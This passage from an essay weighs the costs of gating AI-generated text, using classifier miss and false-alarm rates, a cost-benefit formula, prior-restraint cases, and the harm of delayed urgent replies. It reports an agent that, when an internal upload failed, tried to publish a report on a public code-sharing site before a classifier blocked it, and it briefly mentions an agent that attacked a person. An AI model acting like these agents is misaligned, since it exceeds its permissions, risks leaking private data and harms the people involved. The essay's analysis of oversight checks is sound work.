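|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

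The slower check nearly eliminated false alarms but more than doubled the number of actions the classifier wrongly let through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

A false alarm also disrupts an agent less than a reader. When the classifier blocks a tool call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so the mistake means one more attempt. In one case inside the company, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. If a filter blocks a chat reply and nothing replaces it, the reader doesn't get an answer.

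### When a check is worth its cost

These costs can go into a simple rule. A check on a text is worth running when

p × d × r × L > the cost of the check

- p is the chance that the text is wrong
- d is the share of such errors that the check catches
- L is the loss from a wrong text that nobody corrects
- r is the share of that loss that a later correction can't recover

The factor r accounts for reversibility. It would be zero if a correction recovered the whole loss, and the company could then release the text and correct it afterwards. At r = 1, a correction would recover nothing, so the check would save the whole loss each time it caught an error.

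Suppose that 2 per cent of an assistant's statements about local businesses are wrong, a check catches 60 per cent of them, and each error costs $200 if nobody corrects it. If half the loss would remain after a correction, the check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $200, or $1.20 per statement. If only a twentieth would remain, it saves 12 cents. A check that costs $1, which might buy a minute or two of somebody's time, is worth the money in the first case but not the second. It breaks even when about 42 per cent of the loss would remain. The experiments on corrections are too unlike real customers' situations to show whether the pharmacist would be left with more or less than that.

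The value of r hardly matters for a cheap check. An automated check that costs one cent breaks even when r is 0.004, so it is worth running unless corrections recover more than 99.5 per cent of the loss. Whether a text counts as irreversible or only compensable therefore matters a lot for human approval but little for a classifier, at least until the classifier starts blocking good replies.

The value of d matters just as much. Here is what a check would save per statement, using the same 2 per cent and $200, if it caught errors as often as the testers and the classifier caught dangerous commands. This assumes a lot, because a false sentence is harder to recognise than a dangerous command.

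| Who checks | Share caught (d) | Saving if r = 0.5 | Saving if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the example | 60% | $1.20 | $0.12 |
| Automatic classifier | 89% | $1.78 | $0.18 |
| Human testers, all sessions | 13.6% | $0.27 | $0.03 |
| Human testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.10 | $0.01 |

At $1 per check, human review isn't worth its cost in any case in the table. It is worth even less as a second check after the classifier. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. With r at 0.5, those 6 extra catches are worth about one cent per statement.

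The decline after fifty prompts also means that nobody can apply the rule to one message at a time. Each extra prompt makes people a little less careful with all the others, and judging a trivial prompt on its own leaves out that effect. This is why OpenAI's advice to ask late and combine requests makes sense.

A check is easier to justify when a text has many readers, because the company pays for it once but a wrong text can harm every reader. If each reader of a public page adds the same $200 loss, and r is only 0.05, nine readers are enough to justify the $1 check. The case for a gate is therefore stronger for posts and automated web pages than for private chats, even if the sentences are identical.

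L should include the pharmacist's losses. A company that counts only its own losses will set L far too low, because the pharmacist isn't a customer and is unlikely to win damages. The user who approves an email also tends to overlook losses to others, since she is checking whether the email suits her.

The rule leaves out the correct text that a check blocks. Take 10,000 statements, of which 200 are wrong. The check in the example catches 120 of those. If it also flags 7.41 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones, as the sentence-level guard did on its test sets, it blocks 726 correct statements, or about six for every wrong one it catches. With r at 0.5, the 120 catches save $12,000. Even a free check would then do more harm than good if each blocked correct statement cost people more than about $16.50 on average. With r at 0.05, the limit drops to about $1.65. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per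 cent, the check would block only 39 correct statements, and the limits for the two values of r would be about $306 and $31.

For most systems, whether an automatic gate is worthwhile will therefore depend much more on its false-alarm rate than on latency or computing. The false-alarm rate is also a reason to limit the gate to a narrow class of text where L is large, such as accusations against identifiable people.

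I would not use the rule for the worst cases. If a wrong dosage could kill someone, a small error in p or L outweighs everything else, and few people would accept a dollar figure for L. The rule works best for ordinary mistakes about shops, fares and opening hours.

### The objection from free expression

Courts generally prefer punishing harmful speech afterwards to banning it in advance. In *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891), the English Court of Appeal lifted a temporary ban on an article because its publisher intended to prove at trial that it was true. Until a jury had decided, nobody could be sure that the article had violated anyone's rights. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which a judge had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The officials could still sue for libel. The court allowed exceptions, such as for publishing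 troop movements in wartime, but not for ordinary accusations of misconduct.

The judges had practical reasons for this. A ban in advance requires someone to decide that a statement is false before hearing the evidence, and it suppresses true accusations along with false ones. The public also can't judge whether the censor was right, because it hasn't seen the text. By the time a court awards damages, both sides have presented their evidence and the public knows what the dispute was about.

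A gate on generated text has some of the same faults. A classifier decides in a fraction of a second, without input from the people affected. If the Mill Street pharmacist really had forged prescriptions, the newcomer would want to know, but a filter that blocks accusations might well block that true one.

But the rule against prior restraint limits courts and governments, and a company checking its own model's output is closer to an editor. Newspapers have lawyers read risky articles before printing them, and this isn't usually considered censorship. If the lawyers cut a paragraph, the reporter can still publish it elsewhere. Generated text doesn't have an author who wanted to say it, unless one believes that models have something of their own to express.

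The preference for later penalties also makes sense only if the speaker can be found and penalized. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh is still anonymous, and Walters recovered nothing from OpenAI. If penalties after publication seldom reach anyone, they are a weak substitute for a check beforehand.

That argument answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Readers have an interest in receiving information, whoever produces it. A newspaper's cuts do little damage because readers have other newspapers. If a handful of companies answer most people's questions and use similar filters, a true accusation could disappear from all of them. If a government required the filters and defined what they had to block, it would be deciding in advance what people may read, which is what the court objected to in *Near*.

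The objection is strongest against limits on onward sharing. When the newcomer tells her neighbours about the pharmacist, the speech is hers. She may be wrong and may be liable for it, but a company that stops her from posting is restricting a person rather than its own product.

### When silence does the harm

Withholding a text can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a father asks an assistant what to do because his daughter has swallowed some of her grandmother's heart tablets. The assistant correctly answers that he should call emergency services immediately. If that answer is held for ten minutes for human review, her treatment may start too late to prevent lasting harm.

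A company could let urgent replies skip the queue, but then a classifier has to recognise urgency, and it will sometimes fail. The company could also release the safe part of a reply first. A delay before the whole reply would hold back "Call the emergency services now" along with a later sentence about dosages. With a sentence-by-sentence gate, the first sentence reaches the father within about a second, while the guard is still checking the later one.

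Delay does much less harm in the newcomer's case, because she can wait a few seconds, or a day, to choose a pharmacy. A gate also doesn't have to block the whole reply. It could remove the sentence about forged prescriptions and leave the names, addresses and opening hours, so she would lose only that sentence to a false alarm.

If the accusation was true, though, that sentence was the most useful part of the reply, and the newcomer won't know it is missing. An assistant would normally do well to tell her it had left something out, but it can't easily do so here, because saying it had withheld a claim about the Mill Street pharmacist would still make her suspicious of the pharmacist.
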